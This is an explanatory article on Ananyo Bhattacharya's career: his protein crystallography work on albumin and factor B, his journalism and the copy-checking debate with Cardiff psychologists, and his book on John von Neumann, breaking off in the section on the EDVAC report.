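# Ananyo Bhattacharya: from physics and laboratory research to science journalism and a book on John von Neumann

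## What did Bhattacharya study and discover as a scientist?

Ananyo Bhattacharya is a science writer in London who trained as a physicist, took a doctorate in protein crystallography and did medical research in California before he became a journalist. His first book, *The Man from the Future* (2021), is about the ideas of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum mechanics, game theory, the atomic bomb and early computers. In an interview with the Indian magazine Frontline, Bhattacharya ranked the computing work first because almost every modern computer follows von Neumann's design.

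His career in outline:

- Degree in physics, University of Oxford
- PhD, Imperial College London, with papers on the blood protein albumin in 2000 and 2001
- Medical researcher at the Burnham Institute, San Diego, with a paper on the immune protein factor B in 2004
- Editor at *Research Fortnight*, *Chemistry World* and *Nature* (chief online editor of *Nature* in February 2012)
- 2014–2019: community editor, then science correspondent, at *The Economist*
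- 2021: *The Man from the Future*
- After the book: chief science writer at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a private research centre

The *Economist* dates come from the Royal Society's *Dr Ananyo Bhattacharya*, an author note from the time when he was still writing the book.

Author notes describe Bhattacharya's doctorate differently. Penguin Random House's *Ananyo Bhattacharya* lists biophysics, while the Royal Society's note and the London Institute's *Ananyo Bhattacharya* list protein crystallography, which determines a protein's three-dimensional shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. Both are right, since his fatty-acid paper from Imperial is on crystallography and carries the address of the Biophysics Section of the Blackett Laboratory, the college's physics building. His supervisor was the structural biologist Stephen Curry, who in February 2012 described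 him on the blog site Occam's Typewriter as a former PhD student and still a good friend.

### From a crystal to a structure

Atoms in a protein are one or two ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) apart, a distance thousands of times shorter than the wavelength of visible light. X-rays have a short enough wavelength to resolve them, but a single molecule scatters too few X-rays to measure. In a crystal, a vast number of copies of the molecule line up in the same orientation, and their scattering adds together.

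*Crystallographic Analysis Reveals Common Modes of Binding* (Bhattacharya, Grüne and Curry, 2000), the first of the albumin papers, illustrates the steps well. The group mixed human serum albumin with a large excess of a fatty acid, then grew crystals using polyethylene glycol, a polymer that helps dissolved protein crystallize. Such crystals are wet and delicate. In one from the later anaesthetics work, water and other solvent filled about 49% of the volume, according to *Crystal structure of human serum albumin complexed with the general anesthetic halothane*, an entry in the RCSB PDB, a public archive of protein structures.

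The next step was to put the crystals in the X-ray beams of two synchrotrons, at Daresbury in England and in Hamburg. A crystal in such a beam throws out a pattern of spots, and the group recorded between 17,689 and 24,122 independent ones for each complex. Every spot corresponds to a wave, and adding all the waves together gives a map of where the electrons are, and so where the atoms are:

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F(hkl)| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − α(hkl)]

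Here ρ is the electron density at a point, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and the whole numbers h, k and l label a spot. For each spot, |F| is the height of its wave and α is the wave's phase, or where its crests fall. The brightness of a spot gives |F|, but the pattern doesn't give α, which is also needed to map the electron density.

Bhattacharya and his co-authors got round this by molecular replacement. In this method, researchers take a known structure of the same or a similar protein, fit it into the new crystal by computer, and use the phases calculated from it. Curry's group had already solved the structure of albumin with one fatty acid attached, and the molecules in the new crystals packed in the same way. With these phases, the group could calculate a difference map, which shows electron density that the starting model leaves unexplained. A fatty acid has a long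 greasy tail and an acidic head, the carboxylate group. In the maps it appeared as a tube, usually with a bulge at one end, and the group could tell from the bulge which way round the molecule lay.

The last step is refinement, the repeated adjustment of the model until the spots it predicts agree with the measured ones. The usual measure of misfit is R = Σ|F(obs) − F(calc)| / ΣF(obs), and crystallographers also compute it on a small sample of spots that they keep out of the refinement to detect overfitting. On the 5% that Bhattacharya's group held back, the misfit was roughly 26 to 29%. The resolution, or finest detail in the maps, was 2.44 to 2.70 ångströms, which was enough to trace the overall shape of each tail but too coarse to determine the twist of every bond in it.

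### Fatty acids on albumin

Fatty acids barely dissolve in water, so the protein albumin carries them through the blood. It also carries many drugs. Pharmacologists had known since the 1970s that albumin has two main drug-binding sites, I and II, and that fatty acids could hinder or help drug binding unpredictably. They disagreed about how many sites on the protein a fatty acid could occupy. Most earlier methods had also required chemically altering the protein or the fatty acid, which made the results less clear.

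Curry's earlier structure had shown myristic acid, which has 14 carbon atoms, at five sites and possibly a sixth. But blood normally contains little myristic acid, so Bhattacharya's study tested whether the pattern held for saturated fatty acids with 10, 12, 16 and 18 carbons, including palmitic acid, one of the most important in the body. The study also re-refined the myristic acid structure with better data.

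All five fatty acids occupied the same seven sites, spread across albumin's three domains (its large folded sections). At sites 1 to 5, electrically charged or polar parts of the protein hold the acidic head in a fixed spot, and the tail runs into a greasy pocket whose shape determines how a longer tail fits. At site 3, a longer tail bends into a U. Site 4 is a straight tunnel, and the 18-carbon tail is long enough to poke out of the far side. Site 2 lies where two domains meet, and it exists as two separate halves when albumin carries no fatty acid. A fatty acid there pins the halves together, which appears to be the main cause of a large rotation of the outer domains.

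The shorter acids also bound at four positions where the longer ones did not, bringing the total to eleven. A second molecule of the 12- or 14-carbon acid fitted at site 2. A second molecule of the 10-carbon acid fitted at site 6, and two more bound in the crevice between domains I and III.

At site 7, the maps showed only part of a fatty acid's tail and no head. Site 6 also lacks a fixed anchor for the head, and the group thought binding there was probably weak. The mixtures contained from 12 to more than 40 fatty acid molecules for each albumin, whereas the ratio in normal blood is between about 0.1 and 2. The crystals therefore show where fatty acids can bind when they are plentiful, but not how full each site is in a healthy person.

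The useful result for pharmacology was that fatty acids and drugs bind in the same pockets. Fatty acid sites 3 and 4 lie inside drug site II, and site 7 lies inside drug site I.

### Drugs in the same pockets

In a second paper that year, *Binding of the General Anesthetics Propofol and Halothane to Human Serum Albumin*, Bhattacharya, Curry and Franks (2000) examined the overlap from the side of the drugs. They solved crystal structures of albumin with two widely used general anaesthetics, propofol, which is injected, and halothane, which is inhaled. No high-resolution crystal structure of albumin with any drug had been published at the time. The propofol structure reached a resolution of 2.20 ångströms, according to IBDC, an Indian biological data centre, and a halothane structure reached 2.38, according to the RCSB PDB.

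Propofol bound at two sites. Halothane bound at three at clinically relevant concentrations, and at more when the concentration was much higher. Bhattacharya, Curry and Franks reported that all five of these main sites were pockets that also bind fatty acids. Each pocket has a greasy part and a polar part, and the protein around it hardly moved when the anaesthetic bound. A later review, *Insights into the Structures of Bilirubin and Biliverdin*, places the two propofol molecules in subdomains IIIA and IIIB, where fatty-acid sites 3, 4 and 5 are. Another, *Photoaffinity Labeling of Plasma Proteins*, places two of the halothane molecules at the boundary between subdomains IIA and IIB, where site 6 is.

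A shared pocket can change how the blood carries a drug, and the arithmetic is simple. Let K(D) be the concentration of free drug at which half of the pockets are full. If a fatty acid competes for the same pocket, the drug now needs a concentration of

K(D) × (1 + [F]/K(F))

to fill half of them, where [F] is the concentration of free fatty acid and K(F) is the fatty acid's own half-filling concentration. When [F] equals K(F), the drug needs twice as much as before. A larger share of any dose then travels loose in the plasma, and it is the loose drug that can pass into the tissues.

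When the group soaked halothane into crystals of albumin that already held myristic acid, the anaesthetic displaced the fatty acid from site 6 but not from sites 1 to 5. This fits the view that site 6 binds fatty acids weakly. The drug would be less likely to displace the fatty acid from a pocket that binds it more tightly.

Fatty acids sometimes help a drug to bind, which competition cannot explain. Bhattacharya was second of five authors on a 2001 paper, led by Isabelle Petitpas, that examined one such case, the common anticoagulant warfarin. According to the abstract in Proteopedia's *1ha2*, the group determined the structure of albumin bound to myristic acid and each of the two mirror-image forms of warfarin, at a resolution of 2.5 ångströms. Both forms bound to drug site I in much the same conformation, which accounts for albumin's low selectivity between them. Fatty acids also changed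 the shape of the warfarin pocket considerably. The group concluded that this could explain why warfarin binds more strongly when a little fatty acid is present. A fatty acid can therefore block a drug by occupying its pocket or help it bind by reshaping the pocket from elsewhere on the protein, which may help explain why older results were contradictory.

### Factor B and the "open" shape

After Imperial, Bhattacharya moved to the Burnham Institute (now Sanford Burnham Prebys), where he studied a different kind of protein, factor B. It belongs to the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes. The system tags a microbe with a protein fragment called C3b. Factor B binds to the tag, and an enzyme called factor D then cuts factor B in two. The larger piece, Bb, stays on the tag and becomes an active enzyme that makes more C3b, so the process amplifies itself. Factor B must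 therefore stay inactive until it binds to C3b.

Bhattacharya studied factor B's A domain, which helps the protein bind to C3b and triggers the change of shape that follows. Similar domains occur in integrins, the receptors that cells use to hold on to their surroundings. Integrin domains switch between a "closed" shape and an "open" one, which is typical of an integrin bound to its target. During the switch, a helix at the end of the domain shifts by about 10 ångströms. It was not known whether complement proteins had the same switch.

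Bhattacharya and Liddington (2004) deposited their structure in the public archive in July 2003, and it became available in March 2004. Its resolution was 1.80 ångströms, much sharper than in the albumin work. According to the abstract in the RCSB PDB entry, *A domain of Factor B*, the domain had the integrin-like metal site and was in the open shape, even though there was no C3b in the crystal. This was because the molecules happened to pack so that an acidic group completed the set of atoms around the metal ion, much as a real target would.

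That accident let the group see the domain in its gripping state, but it also limits the finding, because the crystal showed only one of the two shapes. The evidence that the domain could also adopt the closed shape came from computer modelling. The group presented the result as support for the idea that complement proteins, and perhaps 60 other human A domains, share the integrin switch.

Two later structures showed that activating the full protein takes more than changing the shape of its A domain. In April 2004 Ponnuraj and colleagues, in an abstract that Proteopedia reproduces, described a version of Bb engineered to hold its A domain in the active shape, but the enzyme part did not switch on. In 2007 a Dutch group, Milder, Gomes and colleagues, reported the structure of the whole of factor B at 2.3 ångströms in *Factor B structure provides insights into activation of the central protease*.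 They found the A domain in a third state, which they called "locked", distinct from both the open and the ordinary closed forms. A helix from the adjacent linker had wedged into the groove where the movable helix belongs, and the metal site was distorted, with no sign of a metal ion.

They propose that C3b first pulls away the domains at the front of factor B. The wedge then comes out, the movable helix drops into its normal place, and the bond that factor D cuts becomes accessible. On this account, the open shape seen in 2004 occurs only after the lock has gone. Bhattacharya's crystal could not have revealed the lock because it contained only the A domain, without the linker that forms the wedge.

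The Dutch group also used the 2004 structure to get their first phases. They did this by molecular replacement, with Bhattacharya's A domain as one of the two search models.

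## What did he do as a journalist, and what did he think science journalism was for?

Bhattacharya moved into journalism soon after the factor B work. He had been a journalist for fifteen years according to a Royal Society author note written between 2019 and 2021, so he must have started in about 2004 to 2006. He was a senior editor at *Research Fortnight*, which covers research funding and policy; *Chemistry World*, the Royal Society of Chemistry's magazine; and the scientific journal *Nature*. His subjects ranged from genetics and particle physics to science policy and bibliometrics, the statistical study of scientific publications.

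*Chemistry World* lists 17 pieces under his name. In an editorial on the September 2008 launch of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, he asked whether it was time to reconsider funding for particle physics. About half of the pieces are on money, politics or industry. He reported, for example, that MPs had called one of the British research councils "poorly managed", and that a survey of psychiatric drug advertisements had found that more than a third of their claims had no support in the studies they cited. The rest are mostly reports of new research. In one, on his former field, he reported that researchers had used X-ray crystallography to image the largest cellular component yet.

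At *Nature* he ran the website and also wrote some news. RePEc, an index of research publications, lists a signed story from September 2012, "UK technology-boost plan disappoints". His later work at *The Economist* is harder to trace because the paper prints most articles without a byline. The columns he wrote for the Guardian in 2011 and 2012, while he was at *Nature*, show most clearly what he thought journalism was for.

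In the first of these, in July 2011, he discussed the Association of British Science Writers' awards. He accepted that some good science journalism might be "cheerleading" for fascinating work, but wrote that the best stories come from "the troubled hinterland where science meets politics and big business". He thought the awards often neglected these stories.

A marine biologist quoted that passage in Deep Sea News' *Getting on the same page with Science Journalists* and asked Bhattacharya on Twitter whether he really meant that a science journalist's job was not to communicate scientists' research. He replied, in capitals, that he did. A later comment under the post is evidently his, since the writer explains the tweet and uses "we" when giving figures for *Nature*. In it he said he had objected to the word "communicating" because journalists interpret and challenge scientists' results rather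 than act as a conduit for them. He also gave examples of what reporters miss if they cover discoveries without their social context, including nuclear power and the bad scientific advice that farmers in Cumbria received about Sellafield, a nuclear site.

### Should scientists check the copy?

If reporters are there to challenge scientists, it matters whether scientists may read the story first. In the Guardian on 29 September 2011, Bhattacharya opposed copy-checking, the practice of letting a source read all or part of an article before publication. He was content, however, to let scientists check quotations.

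His main reason was that scientists have an interest in how the press portrays their work. In a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, a website about journalism, he argued that practically any story could be controversial, since it might affect a scientist's reputation or next grant application. To be credible, he argued, a journalist has to be independent, "and seen to be so". He gave the example of a story about a cancer cure that sounds too good to be true. He asked whether readers would trust it less if they learned that the researcher had seen almost every word before publication, was running out of money and had just applied to renew a grant.

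His second reason was readability. Reporters choose an angle with their readers in mind, but "the reader is not a scientist's first concern". Scientists who see a draft therefore tend to flatten its tone or add caveats that matter only to other specialists.

A researcher short of money has a motive to make the claims in a story sound more impressive, but no obvious motive to get a species' name wrong. Many of Bhattacharya's critics were asking for help with errors like a wrong name. The marine biologist at Deep Sea News also thought Bhattacharya's argument about tone was backwards. A scientist who flattens the tone may be removing sensationalism, and a missing caveat may be a serious error to anyone who works in the field. Checking their quotations gives scientists little protection if the surrounding text changes the meaning.

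When an article contains a mistake, scientists also suffer much of the harm. A graduate student who studied the "Great Pacific Garbage Patch", an area of floating plastic, commented that most other scientists knew the student's work only from the press and assumed that the student had made any errors in the articles.

The most useful evidence in the thread came from a newspaper reporter who had tried both methods. For one story, the reporter paraphrased the science to the source over the telephone, and two significant errors still got through. For a later one, the reporter sent the whole draft. The scientist and a student caught a serious mistake, but they also moved paragraphs and changed quotations, and the reporter had to go through the piece with the student to separate factual errors from their opinions about newspaper style. This experience suggests that copy-checking catches errors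 that a paraphrase misses, and that scientists do try to edit the story, as Bhattacharya said they would. The reporter decided to send only the key technical paragraphs in future, without quotations, and to keep the final say, which is almost the reverse of Bhattacharya's rule.

Ed Yong, a science writer who joined the discussion, made a stronger version of Bhattacharya's case. He argued that a method of checking has to work even when the scientist is unreliable, and copy-checking doesn't. Nobody would want a reporter to clear a story with Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited work linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Yong had spent seven years at a cancer charity, where he often dealt with the consequences of scientists overselling their research. He suggested sending the copy to an expert with no stake in the story. The marine biologist expected reporters to look for a known opponent instead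 and call the result balance.

In the comment that is evidently his, Bhattacharya said that *Nature* published more than 30 news stories a week and corrected one or two a month, an error rate of roughly 1 to 2%. The arithmetic is about right, since 30 stories a week is some 130 a month. But corrections cover only the errors that somebody noticed and the editors accepted, so the true rate must be higher. *Nature* also has specialist reporters, which most newspapers do not.

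### The Cardiff reply

Three psychologists at Cardiff University, Petroc Sumner, Fred Boy and Chris Chambers, answered him in the Guardian on 11 October 2011. They believed that inaccuracy harms public trust in science far more than a loss of independence does. They also rejected his remark about readers, and said that public understanding was their "overriding concern" when they talked to journalists. The claim about trust is hard to test because readers seldom know whether a source has seen an article, and Bhattacharya's example depends on the reader finding out.

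Chambers, Sumner and Boy had recent experience of bad reporting. They described it in *How can we ensure a future of quality science reporting*, a submission signed on 31 January 2012 to the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the conduct of the British press. They wrote that they had found lower levels of a certain brain chemical in impulsive people. The Press Association and the Daily Mail then presented the chemical as a cause of the summer 2011 riots in England, and The Sun reported that the group was developing a nasal spray to treat drunken violence. The group complained to the Press Complaints Commission, the industry's regulator at the time, and won all three cases.

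They also cited research on dietary advice in British national newspapers, which found that 70% of the claims in one week's coverage rested on insufficient evidence. This is consistent with the low error rate at *Nature*, because the research covered different publications and a reporter can describe a weak study without making factual mistakes.

By the time of the submission, the two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Chambers and colleagues objected only to the view that scientists should never see copy. They called this view self-serving and said it put journalistic pride above accuracy. But they did not want routine copy-checking, which they thought was impractical and a threat to the independence of the press.

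Instead they proposed a voluntary kitemark, or stamp of quality, with up to four stars. A story would earn stars if:

- the reporter had spoken to the scientists directly;
- the reporter had checked the main conclusions and any quotations with them;
- the story linked to the press release or the original paper;
- the scientists could publish a comment beside the story soon afterwards.

Reporters would not have to show their sources any criticism or comment, as long as they kept it clearly separate. This would protect the criticism, but a source could still press for changes to the account of the findings, where exaggeration usually appears. The group cited a survey in which more than half of the public said they would be more likely to trust findings that other scientists had formally reviewed. But under the kitemark, the scientists who did the work would do the checking, so the survey is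 little guide to whether readers would trust the kitemark.

Bhattacharya (2012) had meanwhile widened the argument in *Nine Ways Scientists Don’t Understand Journalism*, which answered nine common complaints about the press. The news service Inside Science recommended the column to its readers on 20 January and noted that it was circulating widely. Many science bloggers disliked it, and Discover's *The Rift Between Scientists and Journalists* called the strength of their reaction surprising.

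One blogger replied the same day on Southern Fried Science with *Nine ways journalists demonstrate they don't understand science*. The first fault on the list was the belief that the inverted pyramid, the standard structure of a news story, works just as well for science. An inverted pyramid puts the main claim first and the details further down. The blogger agreed that it suits news but pointed out that writers can use other styles.

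### The Royal Institution debate

In March 2012 Bhattacharya wrote in the Guardian that reporters should question research and counter exaggeration. On 13 March he and Chambers spoke in a debate at the Royal Institution in London. The Lecture List's *Scientists and journalists need different things from science* presents the debate as a response to the rows over copy-checking. Alok Jha of the Guardian organised it and the writer Alice Bell chaired it. The other speakers were Yong and Fiona Fox, who ran the Science Media Centre, an organisation that puts journalists in touch with scientists.

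Stephen Curry, Bhattacharya's former supervisor, was in the audience. In *The road well trodden*, a post on his Occam's Typewriter blog, he wrote that the two sides had cooled since their first articles. Curry thought the kitemark came from "cloud-cuckoo land", and Fox said that journalists would relish it about as much as a "cup of cold sick". In the comments, Curry explained that it would make reporters too dependent on the scientists they wrote about, whereas the best reporters seek other opinions. One reader correctly replied that the four conditions don't prevent reporters from doing that.

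Another proposal was that reporters should always read the original paper. Curry thought this was unrealistic for someone who files several stories a day, especially in the harder parts of physics, chemistry and biology. He agreed with Bhattacharya on the main point, that a reporter's first duty is to readers, and even thought scientists should help reporters challenge the science.

Yong was less willing to excuse the press. In *More from the peculiarly introspective world of science journalism*, a summary of his remarks, Yong (2012) argued that time pressure cannot be the critical factor, since many journalists under the same pressure do good work. He thought science journalists had come to accept mediocrity in their trade, including "stenography", or simply writing down what a source says. He also noted that most people in the room already cared about quality.

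Chambers used his talk to say what scientists should change. Two days later, in a post on his blog, NeuroChambers' *It's not a job* (2012), he suggested that scientists take responsibility for press releases and add a section headed "What this study does not show", write blogs, and challenge bad science in public. He traced the episode back to the Guardian exchange on copy-checking and announced that the Cardiff group was starting its own research on press releases, so that it could argue from evidence.

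### What the press releases showed

That research led to a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ* by Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, including Chambers and Boy. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* compared 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

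The group looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's, a claim of cause and effect where the paper had only a correlation, and a conclusion about humans from work on animals, cells or simulations. The coders ranked causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the paper's.

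| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, after an exaggerated release | News stories with it, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The group expressed the link as an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For causal claims, the odds of an exaggerated story were 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, when the press release was exaggerated, and 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, when it was not, so the odds ratio was about 20. It was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about humans, although the last figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 15 to 211).

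The table also gives a rough idea of where the exaggeration in the news began. In the sample, 92 stories followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim and 169 followed other releases. At the rates above, about 75 of the first group and 30 of the second were exaggerated, so roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release.

Exaggeration did not clearly help a university get into the news. Of the releases with inflated causal claims, 57% led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

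This is also a correlation, which Sumner and colleagues acknowledged by calling it an association. A reporter might have exaggerated some of the findings even if the press release had not. The group also measured everything against the published paper, so they did not count any exaggeration in the paper itself.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues pointed out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), a follow-up on releases from journals, that scientists approve the press releases their universities issue. This matters to the dispute over copy-checking because it means that much of the exaggeration had already got past the people who wanted to check reporters' copy. It supports Bhattacharya's warning about scientists' interests and, equally, Chambers's decision to start with scientists' own conduct. It also suggests that a reporter who relies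 on the press release will often pass the exaggeration on. The study did not compare stories that a source had checked with stories that no source had seen, so it does not show how many errors copy-checking would prevent.

Causal overstatements in press releases fell after the 2014 study, according to a later paper from the Cardiff group, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020). Universities may have taken notice of the study, though other causes could have produced the same fall.

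Newsrooms have mostly stayed close to Bhattacharya's position. Editors at The Washington Post, *Discover* and *Nature* said in Undark's *Scientists and Journalists Square Off Over Covering Science and 'Getting it Right'* (2018) that their reporters may not show sources any quotations, text or drafts before publication. They encourage reporters to check facts by summarising the material instead. Staff at the medical news site STAT, however, sometimes read back quotations or share short excerpts. *Nature*'s rule in 2018 was stricter than the one Bhattacharya had defended as its online editor in 2011, because he would have let scientists check their quotations.

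### Basic research and business

Bhattacharya also criticised scientists over money. In February 2012 he attacked the impact agenda in the Guardian, the British research councils' policy of asking applicants to say what economic or social benefit their research may bring. According to Curry's summary on Occam's Typewriter, Bhattacharya accused scientists of a Faustian bargain with business. He thought that science had moved too far towards applied work and that scientists no longer appreciated the deep worth of "blue-skies" research, done out of curiosity with no use in view.

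Curry replied in the Guardian with Imran Khan of CaSE, the Campaign for Science and Engineering. They granted that the policy had disturbed the system, but argued that scientists in a democracy can reasonably take some account of political realities. Many causes compete for limited public money, they said, so scientists have to keep making their case. They added, as reassurance, that the head of the council that funds biology had publicly said its panels judge applications on the quality of the science and consider impact only to choose between two of equal merit.

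One reader of Curry's blog wrote that the reassurance certainly did not hold for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of British physics, chemistry and mathematics. The council had also begun to restrict its fellowships to certain subjects, and the reader complained that nobody could tell who chose them. Bhattacharya had followed the EPSRC for years. In one of his *Chemistry World* editorials, he explained why chemists were worried about a change in its funding strategy.

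Another reader disputed the idea of a swinging pendulum. According to a Royal Society report the reader cited, the share of government science spending that went to basic research had risen from just over 20% in 1986 to more than 40% in 2005. On this account, applied research had shrunk in industrial and government laboratories, and politicians now looked to universities to fill the gap. If so, Bhattacharya was right that academic scientists were under more pressure to be useful, but wrong about the cause.

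A third objection was to the usual defence of basic research, that it pays off in unexpected ways. Bhattacharya valued basic research partly for that reason, and Curry agreed. A commenter who knew the literature on innovation replied that case histories of great discoveries are a poor guide, because researchers who trace an invention back to earlier papers assume that papers are what matters. They overlook the skilled people and new techniques that research also produces, which are a different reason to fund it.

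After several exchanges with Bhattacharya on Twitter, one commenter came to think his real target was the leaders of the research councils. The commenter suspected those leaders of being too close to the government, and Curry shared some of that concern.

The quarrel became more public in May 2012, when a group called Science for the Future took a coffin to Downing Street to mark "the death of British science" (BBC News, *Researchers protest over 'death of British science'*). Its members, who included Nobel prize winners, objected to how the EPSRC was run and to its preference for work that industry could use quickly. The council called them unrepresentative, and other scientists criticised the protest. During the argument, Bhattacharya tweeted that he worried when scientists started to criticise others for criticising public bodies in public. Nerlich (2012) singled out the tweet on a University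 of Nottingham blog as ringing true.

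## Why did he write about John von Neumann, and what kind of book is it?

Bhattacharya told Frontline that he wrote *The Man from the Future* partly because he kept coming across John von Neumann's name in fields as different as game theory, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Von Neumann's early work on quantum mechanics was also becoming relevant again, because the effort to build quantum computers had revived questions about the theory that physicists had long put aside. Yet no book explained why one mathematician mattered to all these subjects.

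The other reason dated from high school, when a teacher struggled to say what mathematics was for beyond checking a shopping bill. Bhattacharya wanted to give a better answer. He thought economics, nuclear strategy and companies such as Google and Amazon all depend on mathematics, and specifically on von Neumann's.

The British journalist Norman Macrae had already written a biography of von Neumann, but Bhattacharya felt that it neither gave von Neumann enough recognition nor explained the science properly. The interview dates Macrae's book to 1999, the year of the American Mathematical Society edition in a reading list on BestHub, but the book is older. Stephen Budiansky dates it to 1992 in his Wall Street Journal review, part of which survives in The NewsTalkers' *'The Man From the Future' Review*. Budiansky thought better of the biography than Bhattacharya did, praising it as a sensitive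 account of von Neumann's character.

### How he made it

Bhattacharya quit his job because he couldn't do the book justice in his spare time. The book took about two and a half years. Lockdown came about a year in, so he must have started around spring 2019. He had young children at home, and his wife became the family's only earner.

Bhattacharya worked from published histories, von Neumann's letters, interviews available online, a brother's account of their upbringing and a journal by von Neumann's second wife, Klára Dán. He did not visit von Neumann's archives in the United States. He also put questions to von Neumann's daughter, Marina von Neumann Whitman, who encouraged the project, according to Robinson's (2021) Physics World review, *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*.

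Published sources provide much of the evidence for a history of ideas, since papers and technical reports are dated and later authors cite them. For example, Bhattacharya found a technical history that clarified von Neumann's part in the implosion design for the atomic bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium. The simpler gun design, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another, was not practical for plutonium. According to Bhattacharya, von Neumann persuaded the project's leaders to switch to implosion.

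Such sources are weaker on what von Neumann did from day to day and what he said in private. The papers at the Library of Congress include letters and telegrams to both his wives, financial records and daily calendars. In a review extracted on Book Marks' page for *The Man from the Future*, Budiansky complained that Bhattacharya had not consulted them and relied "entirely on secondary sources", which led to "some inaccuracy and injustice". "Entirely" is too strong, because letters and a wife's journal are first-hand evidence even when somebody else has selected them. Bhattacharya's answer, given to Frontline, was that further work in the archives would add little insight into von Neumann's personality. That is also too strong, because it is hard to know without consulting the papers.

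Bhattacharya mistakenly said in the interview that von Neumann never returned to Europe after the war, but Robinson quotes a letter that von Neumann wrote to his wife about a visit in 1949.

The many anecdotes about von Neumann are a further difficulty. Scott Alexander checked two of them in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The story that von Neumann could recite the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* from memory comes from the friend who tested him. The other, in which he solved a problem on the spot for scientists who thought they needed a new computer, goes back only to an unattributed passage in a 1957 magazine obituary.

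### A biography of ideas

Bhattacharya described the book as a history of twentieth-century science with von Neumann's life woven through it, and said it "was never intended to be a biography." He also called it an intellectual biography, which follows a person's ideas and their later influence more than the events of their life.

The book has eight chapters between a short introduction and an epilogue. The chapters begin with von Neumann's childhood in Budapest, then cover set theory, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, the computer, game theory, the RAND Corporation (a research organisation that advised the American military) and self-reproducing machines. The book follows each idea well past von Neumann's death in 1957. This arrangement makes the subjects easier to follow but blurs their order in time. According to Complete Review's *The Man from the Future*, it comes almost as a shock,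 after chapters on the bomb and the computer, that his great book on game theory appeared in 1944, while he was also working for Los Alamos.

The mathematics is more than decoration. Alexander counted more pages on set theory than on von Neumann's childhood. Morneau-Guerin (2022), who reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America, singled out a passage that uses Lego to explain von Neumann's definition of the ordinal numbers. The definition builds every number out of sets, starting from the empty set:

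0 = { }, 1 = {0}, 2 = {0, 1}, 3 = {0, 1, 2}

Each number is the set of all the numbers before it, so "smaller than" means "is a member of". The rule also works beyond the finite numbers, since the set of all of them is the first infinite ordinal.

Alexander found the book a little scatterbrained because von Neumann worked in so many fields, but he thought Bhattacharya's answer to what connects them, threats to human survival, was inspired. In a 1955 magazine article, "Can We Survive Technology?", von Neumann argued that banning particular technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. Instead of a general cure, he proposed a long series of small, correct decisions.

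Von Neumann's most notorious view was that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. Alexander traced this to the minimax theorem, von Neumann's basic result on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

max(x) min(y) xᵀAy = min(y) max(x) xᵀAy

Here A is the table of the first player's winnings, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. The first player can guarantee a certain average result whatever the second does, and the second can prevent the first from averaging more. On Alexander's reading, von Neumann assumed that the Soviet Union would attack as soon as it could, and concluded that America should attack first. But the theorem applies only if one side's loss is the other's gain, and a nuclear war could ruin both.

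Bhattacharya gives a more historical explanation. According to Morneau-Guerin, Bhattacharya found little support for the charge that von Neumann applied game theory rigidly to the Cold War. In the interview he stressed von Neumann's fear of another totalitarian power and his record of correct predictions about the Second World War. He added that even the pacifist Bertrand Russell had suggested threatening the Soviet Union with a first strike, and that von Neumann dropped the idea once the Soviet Union had enough weapons. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Bhattacharya on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the subject took up about 21 of the 55 minutes. Metacast dates the episode to 11 May 2022.

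### The claim to the stored-program computer

Bhattacharya makes his boldest claim in the chapter on computing. He gave a version of it in *How the information age really began*, an essay published in Engelsberg Ideas on 25 August 2022, the day the British paperback came out. He argues there that the information age goes back much more directly to von Neumann than to Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace or Alan Turing. The essay and the chapter share at least one passage word for word.

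His account begins with logic. In 1928 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for proof that mathematics was complete, consistent and decidable: that every true statement could be proved, that no contradiction could arise, and that a step-by-step procedure could tell whether any given statement was provable. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and cannot prove its own consistency. To do this he turned statements into numbers. If the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 2, for instance, the formula 0 = 0 becomes

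2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90

This encoding turns statements about numbers into numbers. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone who knows the codes can get the formula back from 90.

Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape to show that the answer to the question about decidability was also no. His "universal machine" could imitate any other such machine if its tape carried a coded description of that machine.

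The engineering began separately. In the summer of 1944 von Neumann was looking for ways to speed up calculations for the bomb when he met the mathematician Herman Goldstine on a railway platform. Goldstine told him about the ENIAC, an electronic computer under construction in Philadelphia for the American army. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had invented the machine, which had some 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room about 30 feet by 56, and was built for a single task, calculating artillery tables.

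Von Neumann set out a more flexible design in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, dated 30 June 1945. The EDVAC, the planned successor to the ENIAC, would have five parts: a unit for arithmetic, a unit to carry out instructions in the right order, a memory, an input and an output. The memory would hold both instructions and numbers, making the EDVAC a stored-program computer.

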